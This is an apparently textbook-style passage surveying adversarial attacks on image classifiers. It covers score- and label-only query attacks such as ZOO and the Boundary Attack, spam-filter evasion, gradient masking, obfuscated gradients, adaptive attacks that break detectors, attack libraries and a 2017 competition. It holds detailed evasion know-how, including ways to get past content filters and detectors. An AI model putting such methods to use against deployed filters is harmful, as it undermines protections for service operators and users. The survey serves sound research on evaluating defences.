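Defences give one reason to classify attacks by the answers the attacker can collect. If a model resists gradient-based attacks, its designers may only have hidden the gradient, and an attack that needs only the model's output labels would still work. Brendel and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, a training method that makes gradients vanish. The fast gradient sign method failed on the distilled networks, but their own label-only attack succeeded. They describe the perturbations it needed as fairly similar in size to those for ordinary networks, which is true on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the typical L2 distance was about 50% larger.

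Three of the scheme's classes depend on what the attacker gets from the target, but the transfer-based class depends on having a substitute model. Papernot's attack on MetaMind used both labels and a substitute, so it could be classed as decision-based or transfer-based. Brendel and colleagues call it a variant of transfer attacks and reserve "decision-based" for direct attacks. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) instead lists transfer-based attacks as one of three kinds of decision-based attack. It is safer to record separately whether the attacker builds a substitute and which answers the target returns.

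### Estimating slopes from scores

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly in turn and querying the model after each change. In the four-pixel classifier, the grey image gives B a score of −1. Raising x1 by 0.01 gives −0.96, so the slope is 0.04/0.01, or 4. Raising any other pixel leaves B's score unchanged, so those slopes are zero. This takes five queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so the same method needs 268,204 queries for a single gradient, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

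Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, query the model on both sides of the current value:

slopeᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the quantity the attack minimises, h is a small step (0.0001) and eᵢ is a change to pixel value i alone. The estimate is more accurate where f curves, but a full gradient now takes 536,406 queries.

ZOO therefore estimates the slopes for only 128 values at a time, and updates those values before moving on to another 128. It also searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the photograph, which leaves only 3,072 values to choose. For difficult images, it switches to finer perturbations in stages and concentrates on regions where it has already made large changes.

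On 150 ImageNet photographs, ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded 88.9% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, on which ZOO is based, always succeeded, with changes about a third as large in L2 distance. ZOO ran for up to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per photograph. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues tried to make the network label a bagel "grand piano". The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

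*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, reduced the count by changing all pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies, adds a random pattern u to the image, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two scores:

gradient ≈ (1 / 2σn) · Σ uᵢ·[P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)],

where P is the score of the label the attacker wants, σ is the size of the noise and n is the number of patterns.

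For simplicity, suppose every entry of a pattern is +1 or −1 and σ is 0.01. In the four-pixel classifier, the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) changes B's score by 0.08 between the two queries, which gives the estimate (4, −4, 4, −4). The pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) gives (4, 4, −4, −4). The first entry is always 4, while the others average to zero over many patterns, leaving the true gradient (4, 0, 0, 0).

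Ilyas and colleagues made each gradient estimate from only 50 queries and used it in projected gradient descent. Fifty queries are too few to measure 268,203 slopes accurately, but the attack can succeed with a rough direction. Chen and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method needs only the sign of each slope.

### Finding the boundary from labels

An attacker who sees only labels usually learns nothing from a small change. Raising x1 from 0.5 to 0.51 leaves the grey image labelled A, and so does raising any other pixel by that amount. The attacker needs two images with different labels and can then search between them.

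Suppose the second image has x1 = 0.95 and the label B. The midpoint, 0.725, gets the label A, so the boundary is above 0.725. The next midpoint, 0.8375, gets B, so the boundary is below 0.8375. After six queries, the attacker knows that the boundary lies between 0.746 and 0.753, an interval about 0.007 wide. The true value is 0.75. Each further query halves the interval.

Lowd and Meek used this kind of search in 2005 against linear filters that reveal only whether a message counts as malicious. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with one malicious and one harmless input and changes the first into the second, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must affect the score. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval between that feature's two values to find a point close to the boundary, then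 measures the weight of each other feature by changing it until the label flips again. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most effect per unit of cost.

They proved that the number of queries grows at most polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved, and that the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired.

The attacker can't halve an interval if a feature records only whether a word is present. Instead, the attacker starts with the harmless message and undoes its differences from the desired spam one by one, keeping each change only if the filter still accepts the message. The attacker also tries replacing two differences with one new one. When neither step works any more, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass the filter. Lowd and Meek tested this on filters with more than 250,000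 features, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, and judged the number of queries reasonable.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended this work beyond linear classifiers. It also showed that the attacker doesn't have to map the whole boundary, which can take exponentially many queries in the number of features.

For deep networks, Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise, or from a picture of the target class if the attack is targeted. It then repeats three steps:

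1. Move a short way in a random direction while staying at the same distance from the original image.
2. If the label is still wrong, move slightly closer to the original.
3. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.

The sideways moves matter because the shortest way from the original image to the boundary may not be along the line to the starting point. If the attack on the grey image starts from (0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6), which the classifier labels B, searching along the straight line to the grey image ends at an L2 distance of about 0.32, with all four pixels still changed. Random sideways moves can undo the useless changes to the last three pixels and bring the distance close to the minimum of 0.25.

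On three ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack's untargeted perturbations were typically larger than DeepFool's but smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Because it had less information about the network, it needed far more queries. On ResNet-50, one of the three, it ran the model 1.2 million times per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient calculations. The attacker can stop much earlier if the change only has to be hard to see. In one example, about 10,000 queries produced an image that people would recognise as a cat but the network still labelled a Dalmatian.

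*ADBA* (2024) uses fewer queries by comparing directions without locating the boundary along each one. On the grey image, raising all four pixels by 0.2 changes the label, but raising x1 alone by 0.2 does not. These two queries show that the first direction is better under L∞. Locating both boundaries to within 0.007 would take about twelve queries.

### Partial answers and limited queries

Many services return something between a full list of scores and a single label. Ilyas and colleagues defined three settings to describe such limits and tested a targeted attack in each, with randomly chosen target labels and an L∞ budget of 0.05 on ImageNet photographs:

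| Setting | What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | All scores, for a limited number of queries | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | Scores for the top k labels only | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | The top k labels in order, without scores | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the last two tests, k was 1, so the attacker saw only one label. The attacker also saw that label's score in the partial-information setting but not in the label-only setting. The label-only result comes from 100 images and the others from 1,000.

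When the model returns only its top label and score, the attack starts from a picture of the target class, because the answer for the original photograph wouldn't include the target label. The attack then gradually blends in the original, using the visible score to keep the target label on top.

In the label-only setting, the attack computes its own score by adding random noise to the image 50 times and recording how highly the model ranks the target label each time. An image well inside the target region keeps the label more often than one near the edge. Each score now takes 50 queries instead of one, which probably explains most of the increase from 49,624 queries to 2.7 million.

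The names of the settings can mislead. "Query-limited" describes a budget, while the other two terms describe answers, so an attacker can face both kinds of limit at once. The experiments capped queries in every setting, but at unrealistically high numbers (one million in the query-limited case). "Label-only" also differs slightly from Brendel's "decision-based", because it can include an ordered list of several labels, which reveals more than the top label alone.

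Queries can also cost money. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image filter from the company Clarifai that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. Ignoring the free queries, the three median query counts would cost about $28, $119 and $6,480 per image.

They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for a varying number of labels and published no full list of them. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers, which the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The L∞ budget was 0.1, twice that of the main experiments. This shows that a targeted attack on such a service is possible, but one picture is not enough to estimate a success rate.

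### Unequal comparisons

A higher success rate may only mean that the attacker had more queries or more informative answers. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues reported targeted success rates of 98.9% for ZOO and 26.74% for an attack through a substitute model. The substitute attack needed at most 4,800 labels for all the digits together (starting from 150 and doubling five times). ZOO used scores and could make up to 768,000 queries on one digit for each setting of its distance penalty. The result shows what an attacker can do with plentiful scores, but it doesn't show that ZOO would outperform the substitute attack if it had only 4,800 labels.

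Query counts need the same care, because some are means and others are medians. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier version of the work by Ilyas and colleagues, reports a mean of 104,342 queries for an attacker who sees the top ten scores. The 2018 version reports a median of 49,624 for an attacker who sees only the top one. A few difficult images can raise a mean sharply, so the higher figure doesn't mean that seeing more scores made the attack harder.

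Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, reviewed 164 attacks and sorted them by four properties:

- whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final input (Chen and colleagues call an attack without such queries "no-box")
- whether the target returns one label, the top k scores or all scores
- how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data
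- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model

They found only one attack designed for top-k scores, by Ilyas and colleagues, although many real services return these. They built a stronger one, but an existing attack that used only labels mostly outperformed it. Extra information therefore determines what an attacker could do in principle, but published attacks may not exploit it. Access to full scores rather than labels still makes a large difference. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while the best attack using all scores almost always succeeded.

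Suya and colleagues also repeated a comparison between a new attack, ODS-RGF, which had four substitute models, and the older Square Attack, which had none. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the Square Attack 2,317. The researchers then gave the Square Attack the same substitutes, tried transferred examples first and queried the target only when those failed. Its average fell to 117, far fewer than ODS-RGF needed with the same resources.

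An attack's class should reflect the answers it uses, which may be fewer than the service provides. Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on two Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the researchers withheld them from the attack, so the test was decision-based.

Most of these experiments do not account for the service detecting the attack. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, cost and avoiding suspicion as reasons an attacker may have few queries. The Boundary Attack adjusts its steps so that about half its sideways moves fail. Against a filter for banned images, every failure is an image the filter flags, so a run of 1.2 million queries could trigger hundreds of thousands of alerts. An attacker with an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware faces no such risk and can query it freely. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore treat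 the number of queries left as part of the attacker's access.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that researchers routinely test attacks under favourable conditions, which makes threats look more severe than they are. Unlimited free queries are one such condition. Zhang finds 34.4 attack papers for every defence paper among the works that Suya and colleagues cite. This ratio is weak evidence that defence is neglected, because their review set out to collect attacks.

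## Stating whether the attacker knows the defence

Knowledge of the defence should be classified separately from knowledge of the network, because an attacker can know every parameter of a defended network and still attack it as if it had no defence. An oblivious attacker doesn't know that a defence is in place, while an adaptive attacker knows and designs the attack to defeat it. Researchers began to insist on this distinction after 2015, when defences repeatedly stopped the attacks their designers had tried and then failed against new ones.

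### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed one of the best-known early defences in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It uses the last step of a network, which turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

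1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image. A badly written 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the second network labels new images.

The designers expected defensive distillation to produce a smoother model, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. They tested it with their own saliency-map attack and a limit of 112 changed pixel values. At a distillation temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

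*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) broke the defence in the same month and traced its success to the size of the scores. Suppose an ordinary network gives two labels scores of 3 and 1, so the first gets a probability of 0.88. A network trained at a temperature of 100 needs scores of 300 and 100 to produce the same probabilities during training. Once the temperature returns to 1, the second label's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so the boundaries between labels stay where they were.

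Carlini and Wagner modified the saliency-map attack to divide the scores by the temperature before computing the gradient, and made two smaller changes. Against a distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They say the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

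Carlini and Wagner's three attacks for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, published later in 2016, succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried. When they trained networks at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100, the saliency-map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but the average L2 distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). They say that distillation added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, where distillation raised the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 it raised the distance from 0.33 to 0.60, a large relative increase, although the changes to the images remained very small.

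The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by the temperature, and they could not explain why.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Some designers gave up on labelling adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three attackers:

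- The zero-knowledge attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the detector.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the detector and its parameters.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.

These names are easy to confuse with Biggio and Roli's levels of knowledge. Biggio and Roli's zero-knowledge attacker lacks the model's details, whereas Carlini and Wagner's has full access to the classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), which follows Carlini and Wagner's method, uses the clearer terms "defense-unaware" and "defense-aware".

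Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. One of them, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples made with the fast gradient sign method or the saliency-map attack. Against a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, this detector would catch 81 of the 100 adversarial images in a set of 10,000 but also reject 2,772 ordinary ones, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask designers to report how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of ordinary images.

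The perfect-knowledge attacker evaded all ten. To do this, Carlini and Wagner gave the attack a second thing to minimise, for example

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′) )

ℓ is the penalty on the label from their 2016 attacks, and ℓ_D falls as the detector gets closer to accepting the image. Five detectors made the network no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data sets.

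The study also shows that a detector can rely on a quirk of the data rather than a property of adversarial examples. One method used a difference between adversarial and ordinary digits in certain statistical components. Those components mostly described the border of the image, which is almost always black in MNIST. Standard attacks brighten the border slightly, but an attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

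The most resistant detector ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off and measured how much the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The quantity they had chosen was hard to minimise by gradient descent, so they replaced it with an average over several randomly reduced networks. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, the detector raised the average L2 change needed from 2.05 to 3.68, which was close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10, the change grew about fivefold but remained invisible.

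If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, this detector would have seemed to withstand an adaptive attacker. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, unless the evaluator can explain why the attack failed.

Hiding the parameters helped little. In one test on MNIST, the limited-knowledge attacker trained a copy of the defended network on separate data and made adversarial examples for the copy. These examples fooled the real network 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, and the average change to an image was only 4% larger.

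### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides or spoils the gradients an attack uses without removing the model's errors. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term in a later version of their paper on attacking models through a substitute, and applied it to techniques that produce a model without useful gradients. Their simplest example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradient.

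The fast gradient sign method failed when run directly on distilled networks, but worked at every temperature when run on an undistilled substitute to produce adversarial examples that were then transferred. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could now evade the original method. They explained that it destroyed the gradients some attacks need instead of reducing the model's error, and proposed a revised version.

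Papernot and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which the designer adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. They made these examples with the fast gradient sign method, and then used the same method to attack the trained network, either directly or through a substitute:

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success, attacking directly | Success, through a substitute |
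|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

One paper concluded that training on small perturbations only masks the gradient, while training on larger ones stops the substitute attack. But every test in its table used the same single-step method, and in Mądry's experiments, training with that method gave no robustness to PGD.

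*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Tramèr and colleagues, explains how this happens. Training lowers the loss on the examples that the single-step attack produces. The network can achieve this by becoming robust to all small changes, or by changing its gradients so that the attack produces harmless images while harmful ones remain nearby. Tramèr and colleagues found that even undefended networks easily classified examples made on networks trained this way, so the training had weakened the attack instead of making the networks robust to it. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) still describes the models produced by existing single-step methods as only apparently robust, and adds penalties during training to prevent the masking.

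Gradient masking describes an effect, so a defence can be classified both as gradient masking and by its technique. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* says that distillation can count as gradient masking but lists it separately because it is so well known.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave a narrower name to defences whose design necessarily masks the gradient. They contrast these with networks that learn to mask it during training, as in single-step adversarial training. They found three kinds:

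| Kind | What spoils the gradient | Principle of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step such as rounding has no useful slope, or numerical errors distort it | Compute the gradient as if a similar smooth step stood in its place |
| Stochastic | The defence changes the image or the network at random, so one gradient reflects only one random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of calculations shrinks the gradient towards zero or makes it enormous | Search over different variables, chosen so that the gradient avoids the chain |

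*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) repeats these three kinds as standard definitions.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine argued for robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Each attack stayed within the limits that the designers had set themselves. For several defences, the paper gives the accuracy that the designers reported under their own attacks:

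| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. PixelDefend moves an image towards a more typical one before the network labels it. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, which proposed random resizing, dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over those choices reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

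The new attack only partly defeated Defense-GAN, which redraws a digit with an image-generating network before classifying it. The attack succeeded on 45% of images. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced accuracy to 30%.

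The count of seven papers includes one on a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its developers said they had not intended as a defence. Athalye and colleagues didn't need an adaptive attack to defeat it, because high-confidence examples made by an attacker unaware of the detector already got past it. This result shows that the original test was weak but provides little evidence about gradients.

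### Rounding the pixels

The four-pixel classifier can show the first kind of obfuscation. Suppose its designer rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before computing the scores. The grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, keeps its scores and its label, A. Raising a pixel to 0.51 now has no effect, because 0.51 rounds back to 0.5. The gradient is zero for every pixel and every label, so an attack that follows the gradient never changes the image.

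An adaptive attacker removes the rounding from a copy of the classifier and computes the gradient there. C's score rises by 2 for each unit added to any pixel, so the attacker adds 0.16 to all four. The defended classifier rounds each resulting value of 0.66 to 0.7 and gives C a score of 2 × 2.8 − 5.2 = 0.4. B's score is −0.2, so the classifier chooses C.

Rounding hasn't moved the nearest errors further away. Under L∞ the distances to C and B are still 0.15 and 0.25. Under L2 the distance to C falls from 0.30 to about 0.26, because three pixels can round up to 0.7 and the fourth to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues defeated a set of image transformations, including a similar one that reduces the number of values a pixel can take. They ran the defended network as usual but ignored the transformation when computing the gradient.

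### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
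- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

The rounded classifier shows the last three. The gradient attack fails at every budget, including an unlimited one. But if an attacker changes each pixel by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2, about one attempt in 455 produces the label C.

The most telling sign of a poorly chosen attack is a defence that looks stronger against a stronger attacker. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a lower success rate for the white-box attacker must come from a poor choice of attack. Papernot's first two rows above show this pattern, with 38.54% success through a substitute and 10.12% directly. The pattern also appears in the original paper on thermometer encoding, where the adversarially trained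 network kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% against examples transferred from another network.

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is a valid test for gradient masking only if both attackers have the same goal and budget. A targeted white-box attack can fail more often than an untargeted black-box attack even when the defence does not mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list of signs may not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still mask gradients.

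### Classifying a test as adaptive

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defence has been completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defence changes, a new adaptive attack is needed.

A classification should record what the attacker knew about the defence and whether that knowledge changed the attack. Running the fast gradient sign method directly on a distilled network is a white-box test because it uses all the parameters, but it is not adaptive because it ignores the distillation. For a randomised defence, the classification should also record whether the attacker knew the random values or, as Athalye and colleagues assumed, only how the defence draws them.

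When a paper reports several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend choosing the best attack for each image separately. Suppose two attacks each fool the network on half the images, but different halves. Reporting either attack alone gives an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tries both on every image always succeeds, so choosing the best attack for each image gives an accuracy of zero.

### Who moves last

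The case for adaptive tests assumes that the defender moves first. A company releases a protected model, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. Carlini and Wagner therefore argued in 2016 that a defence must also work against future attacks.

A defence against known attacks can still be useful when the attacker has to move first. Suppose a photo service develops a new detector and runs it on pictures that users uploaded last year. Anyone who altered a picture to fool the old classifier can't revise it now. The detector should therefore be judged by its success against an oblivious attacker, which can be high. One detector in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study caught 98.5% of adversarial digits after it was trained on examples from the same attack.

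This reply is sound but applies to few defences. The same detector, tested on CIFAR-10, caught 70% of oblivious attacks only by rejecting 40% of ordinary images. The advantage of moving last also ends with the next upload if users can see which pictures the service removes. A designer who relies on it should therefore explain what prevents the attacker from trying again.

By 2020 adaptive tests had become the norm, but many were still poor. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. When a paper describes its tests as adaptive, a reader therefore still has to check how hard the designers tried to break their own defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences for language models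 have the same weakness.

Full knowledge of the defence is often one of the favourable test conditions that Zhang criticised in 2026. A designer who claims that a defence withstands every attack within a budget is still right to assume that the attacker has this knowledge. To estimate what a particular criminal could do to a particular service, an evaluator needs evidence of what that criminal can find out.

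## Naming the attack and its settings

Many defence papers of this period described the attacker by naming an algorithm instead of giving a threat model. They called a defence "robust to FGSM" (the fast gradient sign method), for example, but a reader can't tell from that name what the attacker wants or knows. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that defence papers had not yet precisely described all the attacker abilities and limits that matter for security. By then, software libraries and public contests were supplying some of the missing details.

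### What an attack's name leaves open

CleverHans is a library of attack code from 2016. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) includes a sample sentence for reporting results, in which a network was 97.9% accurate on a test set "modified by fgsm with eps of 0.3". The name "fgsm" implies an L∞ limit and a single step. Readers can't tell from the sentence whether 0.3 refers to pixels between 0 and 1, whether any wrong label counted, or whether the attacker computed the gradient on the tested network or on a substitute. The developers also ask users to describe how they prepared the data, which should settle the pixel scale.

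An attack's name may not even identify the algorithm. The CleverHans report's formula for FGSM omits the sign function, probably by mistake. For a gradient of (0.8, −0.3, 0.05) and an ε of 0.1, the printed formula changes the three pixels by +0.08, −0.03 and +0.005, whereas the original method changes them by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1.

FGSM in the Foolbox library searches for the smallest ε that causes an error, while in CleverHans the user sets ε. The same name therefore refers to a minimum-distance attack in Foolbox and a fixed-budget attack in CleverHans. The saliency-map attack also differs, changing pixels in pairs in CleverHans and one at a time in Foolbox.

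Two names can also refer to nearly the same algorithm. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the later PGD differs from it only in starting from a random point. In CleverHans, users can switch off the random start.

### Three libraries

The CleverHans software library was meant to provide standard versions of attacks for training and testing networks. Without them, a network's high accuracy under attack might only mean that the attack was badly programmed. The 2018 edition describes eleven attacks without grouping them. Most appear in earlier sections, including L-BFGS, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The newer ones include the elastic net method, which limits a mixture of L1 and L2 distance, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from random changes to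 the input.

Testing with CleverHans could not guarantee that a model resists the best known attacks, as adaptive attacks on earlier defences had shown. Goodfellow (2018) told researchers in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that it would. In the same year, Kurakin and colleagues, with Goodfellow as second author, wrote that even a suite of attacks prepared in advance is not enough to test a defence.

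*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) has the user separately choose a model, a criterion for success, a distance measure and an attack algorithm, choices that an attack's name combines. An attack can count as successful if it produces any wrong label, produces a chosen label, or pushes the correct label out of the network's top k answers. Another criterion requires only that the probability of the original label fall below a threshold, so it includes confidence reduction, which most researchers had stopped counting as success.

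The 2018 edition of Foolbox has 20 attacks, grouped by what the attacker can observe:

| Group | What the attack uses | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The model's gradient | FGSM, three other simple gradient attacks, two versions of DeepFool, L-BFGS, SLSQP, saliency map |
| Score-based | Probabilities or other scores | Single-pixel, local search, approximate L-BFGS |
| Decision-based | Only the label | Boundary Attack, pointwise attack, three kinds of random noise, blur, lower contrast, precomputed images |

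L-BFGS appears in two groups because its approximate version solves the same problem but estimates the gradients from scores. The groups therefore describe the access an attack needs, however it searches. They are cumulative, so an attacker who has the gradients of an ordinary network can run all 20 attacks.

Foolbox has no group for Brendel's fourth class, transfer-based attacks. Instead, it lets the user build a composite model that takes its labels from one network and its gradients from another. An attack on this composite is "gradient-based" even though the attacker has no gradients from the target, so the term doesn't always mean white-box. "Decision-based" can also mislead, because the group includes both the Boundary Attack, which searches for the smallest adversarial change, and simple blurring. A network that withstands some decision-based attacks may therefore fail against others.

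Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They ask users to report the Foolbox version, the images, the attacks, any changed settings, the criterion and the distance measure. The list has no entry for what the attacker knows about a defence.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the third library, IBM's ART, which was designed for developers who have to protect a system as well as for researchers. ART also handles models other than neural networks, such as decision trees and support vector machines, and includes defences, detectors and a method for finding poisoned training data. The guide to version 1.0.0 describes 18 evasion attacks, including universal perturbations, the adversarial patch, ZOO and the Boundary Attack. The guide doesn't group them,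 but the software makes a distinction similar to Foolbox's. Its black-box attacks need only a model's predictions, while its white-box attacks also need the model's gradients.

Researchers who studied attacks on security software had their own libraries. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists two from the University of Cagliari, where Biggio and Roli work. One tests classifiers under attack, and the other poisons support vector machines by flipping the labels of training examples. CleverHans and Foolbox contained only evasion attacks, so anyone who treated their catalogues as a complete list of attacks would have missed poisoning.

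### The 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference so that defences would be tested by independent teams rather than by their own designers. The contest had separate tracks for attacks that aim for any wrong label, attacks that aim for a given label, and defences. The organisers collected new photographs of the kinds of object in ImageNet, released 1,000 for practice and kept 5,000 secret for the final.

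The organisers ran the teams' programs on batches of 100 images, with a limit of 500 seconds per batch. For each batch, they randomly chose an L∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale and clipped any image that exceeded it. Attack programs couldn't query the defences. Every defence then labelled the images from every attack. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks, and an attack's score was its average success rate over all defences.

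The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. A team from Tsinghua University, TSAIL, won all three tracks. After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated how each entry did against its most difficult opponent:

| Entry | Average score | Score against the hardest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Best defence (TSAIL) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 24th-placed defence | 87.2% | 53.6% |
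| Best untargeted attack (TSAIL) | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Second-placed untargeted attack | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| FGSM, supplied by the organisers | 34.6% | 1.7% |

The average rewards a defence for stopping weak attacks. The raw scores imply that it covered 145 attacks. A defence that stopped 140 of them completely and always failed against the other five would score 96.6%, more than the winner, but a real attacker would choose one of the five. A defence's score against its hardest opponent is therefore better evidence of security, and by that measure the 24th-placed defence easily beat the winner.

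TSAIL's defence used one network to remove the perturbation before another labelled the image. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained the first network on 14 kinds of attack, all with a budget of 16. They compared the classifier's internal responses to the cleaned and original images, rather than the images' pixels. The second-placed team relied on randomisation, a kind of defence that Athalye and colleagues later broke.

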